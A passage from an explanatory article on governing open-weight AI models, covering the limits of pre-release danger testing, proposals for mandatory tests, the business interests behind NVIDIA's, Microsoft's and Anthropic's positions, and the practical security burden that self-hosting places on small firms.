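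Tests before release can miss dangers. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang suggests that developers at least specify which attackers they are testing for, including their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A well-funded team working for a year could get useful help from a model that gave a few students nothing useful in an afternoon.

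A developer that grades its own model also has a reason to put it in the green zone. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the tests would have to be global to work. That would require China's agreement, which he considers possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

Guidance for companies that use models cannot replace these decisions. Once a bank can download GLM-5.3, a criminal can download it too. The bank could choose developers that publish the results of worst-case tests, which might persuade other developers to do the same. But the bank mainly wants to protect itself and its customers, and a stranger's attack may harm other people instead, so buyers probably won't push developers very hard.

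After a model is published, some control passes to the sites that distribute it. They could check who downloads the model or remove versions without safeguards, but they cannot delete copies that people already have. Hugging Face is one of the main distribution sites, and NVIDIA has agreed to buy it.

### Who profits from each position

Shepard notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase NVIDIA's chip sales. NVIDIA is to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, about 86 times the site's annual revenue. Estrada (2026) sees the price as a sign that NVIDIA mostly values the site's position at the centre of open-source AI. The purchase was still pending in early December. NVIDIA also made a $6 billion deal with Poolside, which builds open-weight models, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*.

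In its announcement of the purchase, NVIDIA says it has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face and contributes more open models and data there than anyone else. It promises that users will not need NVIDIA chips. Even if it keeps that promise, it would own the company that decides whether to remove a dangerous version of one of its own models.

Microsoft gains when companies rent models from it instead of hosting models themselves. It also sells security software, and a company that learns it needs more controls might buy some from Microsoft. Scovetta announced the paper on a Microsoft blog whose menu advertises products such as Defender, Purview and Sentinel.

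Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones compete with them. Princen is its top sales executive outside the US and spoke shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. In the same interview, Princen said spending on more capable models would eventually pay off.

A company's income can help predict its position, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The prediction is imperfect, since Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, yet both signed the letter. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

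These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they do not make the claims false. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* suggests that Anthropic's real motives may be self-serving. Even if they are, nobody can recall a downloaded model. NVIDIA and Microsoft concede this in the letter although it hurts their case, which makes it easier to believe. Amodei concedes that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. He also argues against banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, although a ban would protect Anthropic from competitors.

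The magazine's more useful criticism is that mandatory testing and a crackdown on distillation could hold back open models even without a ban. People can check that claim without guessing at motives, for example by estimating what the tests would cost a small developer. Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, so the effect would depend heavily on which models the government exempted.

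Claims need the closest checking when they help the speaker and the other side disputes them. Examples are NVIDIA's claim that openness favours defenders and Princen's claim that open models are riskier by definition.

### Can small firms do all this work?

In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) says that many organisations adopt open-weight models without dealing with the risks. There seem to be no good figures on how many small firms could do this work, but simple arithmetic suggests that few could do all of it.

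A week has 168 hours, so a firm that wants somebody watching its system at all times needs more than four full-time employees. A firm with ten people cannot spare them. It could put one person on call instead, but that person would have to understand servers, model files and security, and the firm would need cover when they were on holiday.

The savings may not cover the cost either. Gilbert says a business that deploys a model has to invest in the people who maintain the system and make sure somebody fixes its vulnerabilities. If a small firm spends $2,000 a month on a closed model, it would save $1,740 a month using Capgemini's figure of 87% lower token prices, which is much less than an engineer's salary. Revolut can spread the cost of its engineers over 2,000 users.

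Hardware may be less of an obstacle. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in asked whether a small company without expensive servers could analyse such an attack. Another replied that four of NVIDIA's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough. That is only a reader's comment, so a firm would need to test it before an emergency.

Small firms can reduce the work by renting an open-weight model from a host that includes filtering and monitoring. They can also choose uses that need few controls. A florist could download a model to draft descriptions of bouquets, give it no customer data and read every draft before publishing it. The florist would still need to get the model from a trustworthy source and keep the computer's software up to date, but wouldn't need a team to monitor it overnight. An accountant who uses a model to process clients' tax returns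 needs much more protection. An accountant who can't provide that protection should rent a model with suitable safeguards or keep the returns away from AI.
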